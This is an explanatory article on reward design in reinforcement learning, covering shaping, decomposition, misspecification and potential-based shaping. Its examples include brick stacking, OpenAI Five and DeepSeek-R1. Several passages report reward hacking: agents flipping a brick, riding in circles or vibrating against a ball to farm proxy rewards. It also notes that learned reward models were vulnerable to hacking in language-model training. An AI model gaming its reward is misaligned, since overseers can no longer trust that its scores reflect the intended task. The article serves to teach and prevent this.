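# Training agents with several reward signals: shaping, decomposition and misspecification

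## What a reward signal is, and why designers use several

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score called the reward. The designer supplies a rule that scores what the program does, instead of showing it the right behaviour step by step, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play board games, robots that walk, and language models that solve mathematics problems.

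The algorithm usually works with one number at a time, but designers usually combine several measurements to get that number. A robot arm may earn a point for each object it puts in place and lose a fraction of a point for jerky movement. A language model may earn one amount for a correct answer and another for following the formatting instructions. Each separately computed signal is called a reward component. Combining them creates a difficulty because the program learns from the total, regardless of what the designer intended each component to do.

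### A robot in a corridor

A robot, the *agent*, stands in a corridor of four cells with a charging dock at the right-hand end. Its position is the *state*. It has two *actions*, a step left and a step right; a step left from the leftmost cell hits the wall and leaves the robot where it was. The *reward* is 1 for stepping onto the dock, which ends the attempt (the episode), and 0 for every other step. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. The best policy here is "always step right", but a robot that learns from scratch starts by stepping almost at random.

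The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives t steps after the first step is multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts three steps from the dock and walks straight there has a return of 0.9² = 0.81. If it first takes one step the wrong way and one step back, the return falls to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Discounting therefore favours speed, even though the reward itself doesn't depend on how fast the robot arrives.

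A *value function* gives the average return from each state under a given policy. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at every step to choose between left and right. The state three steps from the dock then has a value of 0.336. If the robot steps right once from there and then goes back to tossing coins, its average return is 0.425; if it steps left first, its average return is 0.247. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the *advantage* of an action as the action's value minus the state's value, so stepping right has an advantage of +0.089 and stepping left has an advantage of −0.089. Many learning algorithms make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable, then estimate the advantages again under the changed policy.

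### When success is too rare to learn from

The coin-tossing robot reaches the dock sooner or later because it can undo a wrong step. In many tasks, mistakes can't be undone. Suppose success takes 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, and one mistake ruins the attempt. Random behaviour then succeeds with probability (1/4)^20, or about one in 1.1 trillion. A simulator running a thousand attempts a second would take about 35 years, on average, to produce the first success. Until then, every attempt returns 0 and every estimated advantage is 0. An attempt that goes wrong at the last choice scores the same as one that goes wrong at the first, so the algorithm has no basis for favouring either.

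This is the problem of *sparse reward*, a reward that is zero almost everywhere. If the designer adds a reward for getting the first ten choices right, random behaviour earns it about once in 4^10, or 1,048,576, attempts. Once the agent has learned the first half, the second half takes about another million attempts. The expected training time falls from thirty-five years to thirty-five minutes. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the agent learns each half from a single success and that the designer knows where the halfway point lies. Still, it explains why few designers of long tasks reward only final success.

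### How language models learn from rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how reinforcement learning changes when the agent is a language model. The prompt is usually the state and the model's whole answer is one action, so an episode lasts a single step, with one reward for the complete answer and no discounting. The policy starts as a model already trained on large amounts of text, and a penalty term helps keep it close to that starting point during training.

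A widely used algorithm for this setting is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Older methods train a second network to estimate the value of each state. GRPO does without it: the model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares their rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

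$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Programmers add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards in a group are identical. The update then raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of the others, with a limit on the size of each update.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with 16 answers to each question. The simplest reward, used in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87. A correct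 answer therefore has a stronger effect on the model when fewer of the other answers are correct. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

The problem of sparse reward therefore returns when every attempt in a group fails. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, all 16 attempts in a group will fail about 85% of the time. At a success rate of 15.6%, they will all fail only about 7% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in DeepSeek's report, began training with a 15.6% success rate on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and finished at 77.9%. The 7% is only a rough guide, because AIME was the test and not the training set, and real questions vary in difficulty. But it suggests why a reward for correct final answers can work well for a model that already succeeds occasionally, even though it is nearly hopeless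 for a random agent on a long task.

### Three reasons for several signals

Most practical tasks have more than one aim. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list what a reward for driving might have to cover: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. The designer has to identify all of these, assign each a number, and combine the numbers into one, commonly by a weighted sum. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and cyclists would choose different weights, and Knox and colleagues expect the right balance to differ between regions and even for the same car in different contexts.

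The same problem occurs on a smaller scale with language models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted components, one for accuracy and one for placing the reasoning between prescribed tags. The model reasoned well but mixed English and Chinese within a chain of thought. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a component equal to the share of words in the target language. DeepSeek's experiments showed that this slightly reduced performance, but it kept the component because people prefer text they can read. Readability was therefore a second aim, not a means of improving accuracy. Designers still have to choose how many components to use. Among the replications surveyed in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), most teams paired accuracy with format, while Light-R1 paired accuracy with length and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero used accuracy alone.

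A designer may also have a single clear aim that yields reward too rarely, as in the 20-choice task. Driving is again a real example. Much of a trip's value depends on whether the car arrives, but the trip may last minutes or hours, so the final outcome does little to show which of thousands of steering decisions mattered. Designers then add rewards along the way only to help the agent learn, and would not need them if it could learn without them.

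Other aims, such as helpfulness or tact, can't be measured with a formula. Lambert traces the origin of reinforcement learning from human feedback to such hard-to-specify problems. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Designers who cannot measure what they want often combine several partial substitutes. DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness, on 66,000 pairs of answers, and another for safety, on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the helpfulness preferences by judging each pair four times, so the helpfulness score predicts that model's judgments rather than those of users.

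Several of these reasons often apply to the same system, so it helps to know why each component was included. A component that represents a second aim belongs in the agent's final evaluation, but one that only helps the agent learn does not. A component that substitutes for something unmeasured needs to be checked against that thing in some other way before anyone trusts a high score.

### Adding guidance and splitting the objective

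Shaping and decomposition both produce a reward with several parts, so they are easy to confuse. *Shaping* adds to the true reward a second reward for behaviour that the designer does not want for its own sake. The halfway reward in the 20-choice task is an example. *Decomposition* splits an existing objective into components without adding to it. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system for explaining the behaviour of trained agents, prompts a language model to rewrite the code of a reward function so that it returns a list of component rewards instead of one number. An engineer can then see whether the agent slowed down to save energy or to avoid an obstacle.

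The word "shaping" comes from animal training. In *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Peterson recounts how the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl in 1943, and how Skinner first used the term in print in 1951. Trainers shape an animal by reinforcing successive approximations to a target response, as *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* describes. They stop rewarding rough attempts once better ones appear, whereas a shaping reward for a machine often stays in place throughout training.

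One way to tell a shaping reward from part of the objective is to imagine a learner so good that it needs no help. It would still learn to do what the designer wants without any shaping rewards, but it would learn to drive into things if the penalty for collisions were removed. Knox and colleagues admit that the test is harder to apply when nobody has written the objective down. They nevertheless judged that 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed on reinforcement learning for driving included shaping, with two more arguable cases. The rewarded habits included keeping to the centre of the lane and not changing lanes, which are both usually sensible. But a car that loses reward for changing lanes has a reason to stay in its lane when a pedestrian ahead is behaving erratically, and a designer who thinks of the lane penalty as part of the objective will not look for that fault.

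### True reward, proxy reward and reward hacking

The *true reward* is the objective the designer wants achieved, even if no one can write it down or measure it. The *proxy reward* is the one the agent trains on. Any mismatch between them is *misspecification*, whether the proxy leaves something out, measures it badly or gives it the wrong weight. *Reward hacking* is behavior by a trained policy that raises the proxy reward in ways that don't serve the true reward, or that harm it. A misspecified reward can look harmless while the agent is too weak to exploit it.

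The corridor robot's true reward is 1 for docking. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus for every step to the right but, by oversight, no penalty for steps to the left. With a bonus of 0.2, docking is still the best policy. From the cell next to the dock, stepping onto the dock earns 1.2, while stepping back and forth forever has a discounted return of only 0.95. Raising the bonus to 0.3 is enough to make never docking the best policy under the proxy reward, because docking then earns 1.3 and stepping back and forth earns 1.42. A learning algorithm that finds this policy is working correctly. As *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) notes, an added signal can change which behaviour is optimal; the known exception is potential-based shaping, which adds only the discounted change in a number assigned to each state.

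*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal treatment of whether a designer can find a proxy that no agent can hack. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, this is nearly impossible. It holds only in trivial cases, where one of the two rewards is constant or the proxy is the true reward on a different scale. This is because expected return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Outside the trivial cases, some change in those frequencies raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

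That result concerns what exists among all possible policies and doesn't show whether training will ever find the harmful change. Skalse and colleagues also show that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist when the set of policies is finite. The strict definition is too demanding in practice, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls for one that designers can use. This definition should apply only to proxies that were reasonable to begin with, since a reward unrelated to the task is just a bad reward. It should also set a threshold of true reward below which the result counts as hacking rather than ordinary imperfection.

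For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used rules that check the answer instead of learned reward models, because it had observed that such models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. Rules of this kind cannot check helpfulness or safety, so DeepSeek used learned reward models for those. It limited them to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer training on them may lead to reward hacking.

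## Splitting a task into rewarded parts

When a designer splits a task into rewarded parts, most of the parts measure the final outcome, a subgoal, the distance to a subgoal, resources used or rules broken, or the style of the behaviour. What they measure affects how soon the agent gets useful feedback and how much reward it can get without finishing the task.

### What a component can measure

The agent receives a reward for the final outcome when it has done what the designer wants, for instance when the program it wrote passes its tests. If the check is sound, this is the hardest reward component to get without doing the task, but it is often sparse.

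Rewarding subgoals, such as picking up an object, gives the agent feedback before it completes the whole task. The designer needs only a list of steps and a way to detect each one. However, the agent may settle for a subgoal whose reward is high enough instead of finishing the task. It also still gets no feedback between subgoals.

A distance reward increases as the agent gets closer to its target. *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026) uses one to train a robot to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. The robot loses reward in proportion to its gripper's distance from the object, then earns reward for a stable grasp and for progress towards the goal. Pushing and sliding an object have no such split, because each is a single step. A distance reward can also penalise necessary movements. If a wall stands between the gripper and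 the object, the arm loses reward while it moves away from the object to get around the wall.

Penalties for costs and broken rules account for harms that a measure of success leaves out, such as strain on a robot's motors. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice of turning each constraint on a robot's motion into a reward component. In its method, a language model selects the rules that adjust the components' weights during training. Penalties discourage exploration, since a robot that stands still breaks few rules. To make exploration easier, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, started with small penalties and increased them as the robot stayed upright for longer.

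Rewards for style or format are easy to check and easy to learn, but they do not measure success at the task. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), a language model earns 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a well-formatted one, even if it is wrong. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* cites a replication, Open-Reasoner-Zero, in which the format reward reached its maximum within about 60 training steps. After that, the format reward has almost no effect under GRPO, because a reward that every answer in the group earns cancels out of the advantages. The survey found no rigorous experiment showing that format rewards help.

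Designers also use novelty bonuses, which pay for reaching unfamiliar states whether or not these bring the agent closer to its goal.

Each component must reward something the designer can measure. Rewards for walking usually compare a robot's speed with a commanded speed, but a humanoid robot cannot measure its own speed without a motion-capture system or a well-calibrated estimator. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) therefore rewarded acceleration, which an onboard sensor measures directly. A plain penalty for missing the goal acceleration g would be −(a − g)², where a is the actual acceleration. They added g² to get a(2g − a), then divided by a constant. A robot that stands still earns zero, and one that matches the goal earns the most.

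A robot walking at a steady speed isn't accelerating, so Bohlinger and Peters needed a second reward component for holding its speed, which they estimated by adding up past accelerations. Two simulated humanoids learned to walk from 12 to 14 minutes of experience. However, the simulated sensor had no noise, and Bohlinger and Peters expect errors to accumulate in the second component on a real robot.

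### Stacking one brick on another

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, compared several ways of splitting the same task. A simulated robot arm had 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. They used these components:

| Component | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Fingertips are close to the first brick | 0.125 |
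| Grasp | First brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | First brick is on the second | 1.00 |
| Distance to first brick | Rises smoothly as the fingers approach | 0 to 0.125 |
| Distance to second brick | Rises smoothly as the arm brings the held brick closer | 0.25 to 0.5 |

Popov and colleagues trained ten agents on each of four versions of the reward. With the stacking reward alone, the agents made no progress. Adding a grasping reward led them to learn to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a reaching reward made grasping much quicker to learn, but the agents did not progress beyond grasping. Only the full version, which added a second distance reward, produced agents that stacked the bricks. Learning took fewer than 10 million steps, which 16 robots could collect in under ten hours.

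The full version added both distance rewards at once, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. The reward based on distance to the second brick probably mattered more, because agents could already grasp without it.

*FlowDPG* (2026) tested the effect of removing reward components separately on a robot that had to open a small case, handle the pods inside, close the case and put it down. Stage coverage measured how far the robot got through this sequence. Without a reward for progress within each stage, coverage was 80%. Without a bonus for completing a stage, it was 76%, because the robot had little incentive to finish a sub-task instead of hovering near its end. With only the final reward, coverage fell to 60%, lower than before reinforcement learning began. The robot often skipped the pods and put the case straight down. Holding a closed case looks much the same before and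 after handling the pods, and the final reward did not distinguish the two situations.

These results favour rewarding both progress and completion. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the same combination, with rewards that rise from stage to stage and further rewards for progress within each stage.

### How the brick rewards failed

Popov and colleagues ran into three unexpected failures while designing their reward components. In one, the agent learned a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking, because it received the same reward for any grasp that lifted the brick.

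In another case, the agent flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. The designers had reasoned that the brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it, but their program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. DeepMind (2020), where Popov's team worked, later explained that this point was on the bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. A reply to a comment on the LessWrong post *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity* adds that the agent earned a fixed amount once this face was above 3 cm, and no more for lifting it higher. Flipping the brick therefore earned the whole grasping reward.

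In the remaining failure, the agent kept holding the brick because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. This could happen even without any measurement error.

### When holding pays better than stacking

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how this happens. It assumes that the agent collects rewards at every step. The agents in Popov and colleagues' experiment evidently did, because the successful ones had average returns above 100, which would be impossible if each reward component were given only once.

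Suppose the agent is holding the brick with 100 steps left. Holding on pays 0.25 a step, or 25 in total. An attempt to stack the brick takes 10 unpaid steps. With probability p it succeeds and pays 1.0 for each of the other 90 steps; otherwise it pays nothing. The attempt is worth 90p on average, so trying is worthwhile only if

$$90p > 25, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.28 \text{ (approximately)}.$$

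This is no obstacle to a skilled agent. Popov and colleagues' trained agents stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials, which would earn an average of about 86 per attempt. But a beginner that succeeds once in 20 tries earns an average of only 4.5, about 20 less than by holding on. Letting go therefore has a negative advantage, so the algorithm makes it rarer and the agent gets even less practice at stacking. Stacking is still the best policy under this reward, whereas the corridor robot with the 0.3 bonus earned more by never docking. But the brick-stacking agent has to score lower for a while before it can score higher.

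The threshold depends on details that a designer may not think of as incentives. With 20 steps left, p has to exceed 0.5, and with 13 left, an attempt isn't worthwhile even if success is certain. But if the agent can recover from a failed attempt and be holding the brick again 20 steps later, the threshold with 100 steps left drops to about 0.10. A one-time reward of 0.25 for the first grasp would remove the problem, since the agent would lose nothing by letting go. But the designer would have to make sure the agent couldn't earn it again by dropping the brick and picking it up.

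The full version of the reward makes holding the brick even more attractive. Its second distance reward appears to replace the flat 0.25 with up to 0.5 a step when the held brick is close to the stacking site, which would raise the threshold to 0.56. Yet this was the version that worked, probably because an arm already holding the brick over the right spot succeeds much more often when it lets go.

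### The reward table of OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five was a system for playing Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions. A game lasts about 45 minutes and involves some 20,000 decisions, so a reward for winning alone would be very sparse. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list 21 reward components, which the team chose at the start of the project from its own knowledge of the game and later changed only slightly. They include:

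| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | One hero |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Striking the final blow on a unit ("last hit") | −0.16 | One hero |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | One hero |

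The designers subtracted 0.6 for killing an enemy because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which have their own rewards, and the total would otherwise have been too high. For the same reason they subtracted 0.16 for a last hit, which leaves a total of about 0.4. When components overlap like this, you can't always tell from one component's weight whether an event raises or lowers the agent's total reward.

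The table also lists a larger reward for destroying a barracks than for winning, but the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. A barracks destroyed after 20 minutes is therefore worth about 2.2, and one destroyed after 40 minutes about 0.8. The designers reduced the rewards over time because heroes become far more powerful during a game. Without this correction, the largest rewards would come late and the agent would learn little about the opening.

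When training OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, OpenAI gave two-thirds of the reward for destroying a building gradually, as the building lost health, and the last third when it fell, so the agent was rewarded for progress as well as for finishing. OpenAI also subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's own. OpenAI Five trained mostly against copies of itself, and without this subtraction both sides could have raised their rewards by collecting gold without trying to win.

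Individual rewards could also lead a hero to pursue its own score at the team's expense. Berner and colleagues therefore blended each hero's reward with the team average, using a weight called team spirit. At a team spirit of 0.5, a hero that earns 1 while its teammates earn nothing receives 0.6, and each teammate receives 0.1. The designers ultimately wanted full sharing, but found that less sharing early in training made it clearer which hero's actions had earned the reward.

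The reward was loosely based on potential-based shaping, but that method's guarantee that the best policy stays the same did not apply. A smaller experiment tested how much the extra reward components helped. An agent trained only on winning and losing reached a skill rating of 155, well above the rating of about 105 for a scripted opponent that could defeat beginners. But it needed much more training than an agent with the full reward and played the opening less well. The version that beat the champions had a rating of 254. The extra components clearly saved training time, but the experiment was too small to show whether an agent could have reached championship level without them.

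### A humanoid robot's reward in 2026

Robot designers still write long tables of this kind. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SSR*, trained a humanoid robot to cross stairs, gaps and platforms using 22 components in three groups. These are some of them:

| Group (weight) | Component | Weight within group |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (1.0) | Moving at the commanded speed | 1.0 |
| | Turning at the commanded rate | 0.8 |
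| | Keeping the body upright | 0.5 |
| | Using motor torque | −0.6 |
| | Bending joints away from their default positions | −1.8 |
| | Stumbling | −2.0 |
| | Exceeding torque limits | −6.0 |
| Foothold (0.25) | Placing the feet on well-supported ground | 1.0 |
| Style (0.2) | Moving like recorded human examples | 1.0 |

None of the 22 reward components directly rewards crossing an obstacle. Yu and colleagues judged the robot by how often it kept going for 20 seconds, but trained it mainly to match a commanded speed. The speed reward is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. When the commanded speed is 1 metre per second, a robot moving at half that speed gets 0.37 and one standing still gets 0.02. A serious loss of balance ends the attempt and stops all further reward, so the robot can collect more reward by staying upright.

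The designers tested the foothold and style reward groups by training one version of the robot without each. Without the foothold reward, the robot moved more aggressively, stepped on edges more often and completed fewer crossings. The full version predicts where a swinging foot will land and rewards a safe landing before it happens. When the designers rewarded the robot only on contact, it often corrected its step too late. Removing the style reward raised average power use by 18% on upward stairs and by 48% on gaps, so copying human movement also saved energy. With all three reward groups, the real robot completed 20 out of 20 attempts on stairs in each direction and 19 out of 20 over an 80 cm gap.

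The size of such weights depends on the units of each component as well as its importance, so the weights can't be read as a ranking of what matters. *STEP* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained another humanoid with weights that range from −0.00000015 for leg torque to −10 for hitting something with a part of the body other than the feet. The first weight multiplies the sum of squared torques, which can reach tens of thousands. Yu and colleagues divide each torque by its maximum before squaring it, so their weight for a similar penalty is −0.6. Designers therefore need to compare what each component typically contributes to the total before they set the weights.

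Simpler tasks may not need a long list of reward components. Seo and colleagues taught two kinds of humanoid to walk over rough ground with fewer than ten, adding a component only when they needed it. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the policies worked on real robots. They argue that a short list is easier to tune. Their robots didn't have to cross gaps or climb platforms, though, so the result doesn't show that Yu and colleagues could have used fewer components.

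### Starting partway through the task

A designer can also make success more common without adding rewards, by starting some episodes close to the goal. In the 20-choice task, an agent with only the last choice left to make succeeds one time in four. Once it has learned that choice, it also succeeds one time in four when it starts two choices from the end. If each attempt starts at a random point in the sequence, and the agent again learns each choice from a single success, it needs at most about 1,600 attempts on average, compared with 1.1 trillion if it always starts from the beginning.

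Popov and colleagues tried two ways of starting the agent partway through the task. In the simpler one, they started some episodes with the brick already in the gripper. Agents with only the stacking reward still learned nothing, but results improved for every other version of the reward, and some agents now learned the full task without any distance rewards. In the other, a controller they had already trained performed the task for a random number of steps before the learning agent took over. The stacking reward alone was now enough, and all the agents learned to stack the bricks from the normal starting position within 1 million steps, or less than an hour's work for 16 robots.

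This method leaves the reward unchanged, so it gives the agent no new reason to hold on to the brick or flip it over. But the designer must be able to put the robot into the intermediate states, and needs a person or program that can already do at least part of the task.

Demonstrations can also guide learning more directly. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) found that a simulated five-fingered hand could learn to use a hammer or open a door by reinforcement learning alone, but only after much manual work on the rewards. When the agent first learned to imitate 25 demonstrations per task, the experience it needed fell to the equivalent of a few hours on a real robot. People recorded most of the demonstrations in virtual reality, but without a sense of touch they struggled to turn a pen in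 the hand. For that task, the researchers took demonstrations from an agent they had trained at length on a carefully shaped reward, so they still had to design the extra rewards.

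## Adding guidance without changing the goal

Extra rewards helped most of the agents in the previous section, but the agents' designers had no guarantee that the best policy under the full reward was the one they wanted. Potential-based shaping provides this guarantee, because an agent that moves forward and then back loses whatever extra reward it gained.

### A bicycle and a soccer robot

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. They report that the agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres' radius around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). It earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards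 the goal and lost nothing on the rest. Some retellings, such as the one in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), describe the agent as circling the goal instead.

A soccer robot went wrong in a similar way, according to an anecdote rather than a published experiment. Its trainers rewarded it for touching the ball, and it learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. Like the agent in the previous example, it could earn the extra reward repeatedly without getting any closer to what its trainers wanted.

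An obvious remedy is to give each bonus only once. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) did this for an agent that moved between street-level photographs towards a destination. The agent earned early rewards within 200 metres of the goal, such as half the goal reward at 150 metres. To stop it from lingering there to collect more, the designers gave these rewards only once per location and only while the agent was getting closer to the goal. An agent that took a longer route past more locations could still earn slightly more than one that went straight there. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the general point that an agent can't collect a one-time bonus repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which route is best.

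### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack a particular form. To use this form, the designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount factor of the original task. Their theorem is that every policy that is optimal with this reward added is also optimal without it, and vice versa. This holds even if the potential is a bad guide to the task.

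Suppose a robot starts two steps from its goal, with γ = 0.9 and a true reward of 1 for arriving. A designer adds a naive bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal. If the robot walks straight there, its return is 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 1) = 2.8. If it steps forward and back forever, it collects the bonus on every other step, and its return is

$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26.$$

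Now suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, so it is −2 at the start, −1 one step closer and 0 at the goal. The first step forward earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and the step onto the goal earns 0 + 1 = 1. A step back from distance 1 to distance 2 earns 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8. An agent that walks to the goal therefore collects 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 in shaping reward. Each round of stepping forward and back collects 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38, so an agent that repeats it forever also collects 0.38/(1 − 0.9²) = 2.

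| Behaviour | Return with naive bonus | Potential-based shaping reward | Return with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 2.8 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Step forward and back forever | 5.26 | 2 | 2 |

Both behaviours collect the same shaping reward, so only the true reward separates them. This depends on the γ in the formula. If the shaping reward were just the difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), each round would add 1 for the step forward and subtract only 0.9 for the step back, because the later loss is discounted, leaving a net gain of 0.1 per round.

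The proof of this half of the theorem takes one line. Along any path from s₀ to s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[ \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the episode ends in a state with zero potential, only −Φ(s₀) is left. If it never ends, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Either way, the total depends only on the starting state, so adding it doesn't change how policies rank. In the example, Φ(s₀) is −2 and the total is 2.

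Because this holds for every path, it also holds on average when the outcomes of actions are uncertain. Klassen points out that the result covers more than the best policy. Shaping lowers the value of every policy in state s by exactly Φ(s), so a policy that was close to optimal before shaping is equally close afterward.

### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that the form is necessary when the designer has no further knowledge of the environment. For any shaping reward that lacks this form, someone could construct an environment in which it makes a worse policy optimal. The reward may still be harmless in the designer's actual environment.

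The corridor robot's bonus for stepping right is not a difference of potentials, yet it left the best policy unchanged when it was 0.2, though not when it was 0.3. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that harmless rewards of this kind exist in every non-trivial environment. But to use one, a designer has to work out how large it can be before it changes the best policy, which usually requires already knowing a good deal about the solution.

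### How episodes end

The cancellation fails if an episode can end in a state with nonzero potential. Suppose a dead end two steps from the start ends the episode with no reward, but the designer has assigned it a potential of 3. By the formula above, an agent that goes there keeps 0.9² × 3 = 2.43, more than the 0.9 in discounted true reward it would get for reaching the goal. Terminal states therefore need a potential of zero.

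Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so the potential added by the last step of an episode is never subtracted. The same happens when a programmer cuts training episodes off after a fixed number of steps. Klassen adds that in tasks without discounting, every policy must eventually reach an end.

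Setting terminal potentials to zero can make the reward for reaching the goal negative. If the state next to the goal has a potential of 5 and the goal reward is 1, the last step gives 1 − 5 = −4. The agent received the 5 earlier, so its total reward is correct, but the first time it reaches the goal, it sees a large loss. Müller and Kudenko therefore recommend keeping potentials between zero and the goal reward when only the goal gives a reward and the agent's value estimates start at zero.

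### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. An optimal action then earns exactly zero in total reward, on average, and any other action earns less, so the agent can recognise a mistake at once. A designer who knew those values would not need to train the agent, but designers can often estimate them. Klassen describes two such estimates from Ng and colleagues' experiments. One was for a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction only about 80% of the time. There, they used minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8.

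In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Here the potential was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t,$$

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is roughly how many steps the direct route to the goal takes. If t is 40, collecting the first flag raises the potential from −36 to −28. This turns a list of subgoals into rewards that the agent can't farm. A grasping reward built this way would also have removed the brick-stacking agent's reason to keep holding the brick, since it would have added the same total whether the agent held on or let go.

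Many algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state, and improve it with experience. A potential works much like a first guess at these values. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent whose Q-values start at the potential makes the same updates as an agent that starts without the potential and receives the shaping reward. If an agent stores its Q-values in a table, a designer can set the initial values to the potential instead of adding a shaping reward. Setting initial values is harder when a neural network computes the Q-values, so shaping is still useful there.

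The equivalence also explains why an ideal potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the ideal potential and varied only its initial Q-values. When these started at 0, the agent soon learned short routes to the goal. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. With initial values of 1, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all. With initial values of −1, almost any action turns out better than estimated, so the agent repeats whichever one it tried first.

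One suggestion is to add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, which has much the same effect as changing the starting Q-values. But the constant can distort the reward for entering a terminal state, so this method suits long episodes better than short ones.

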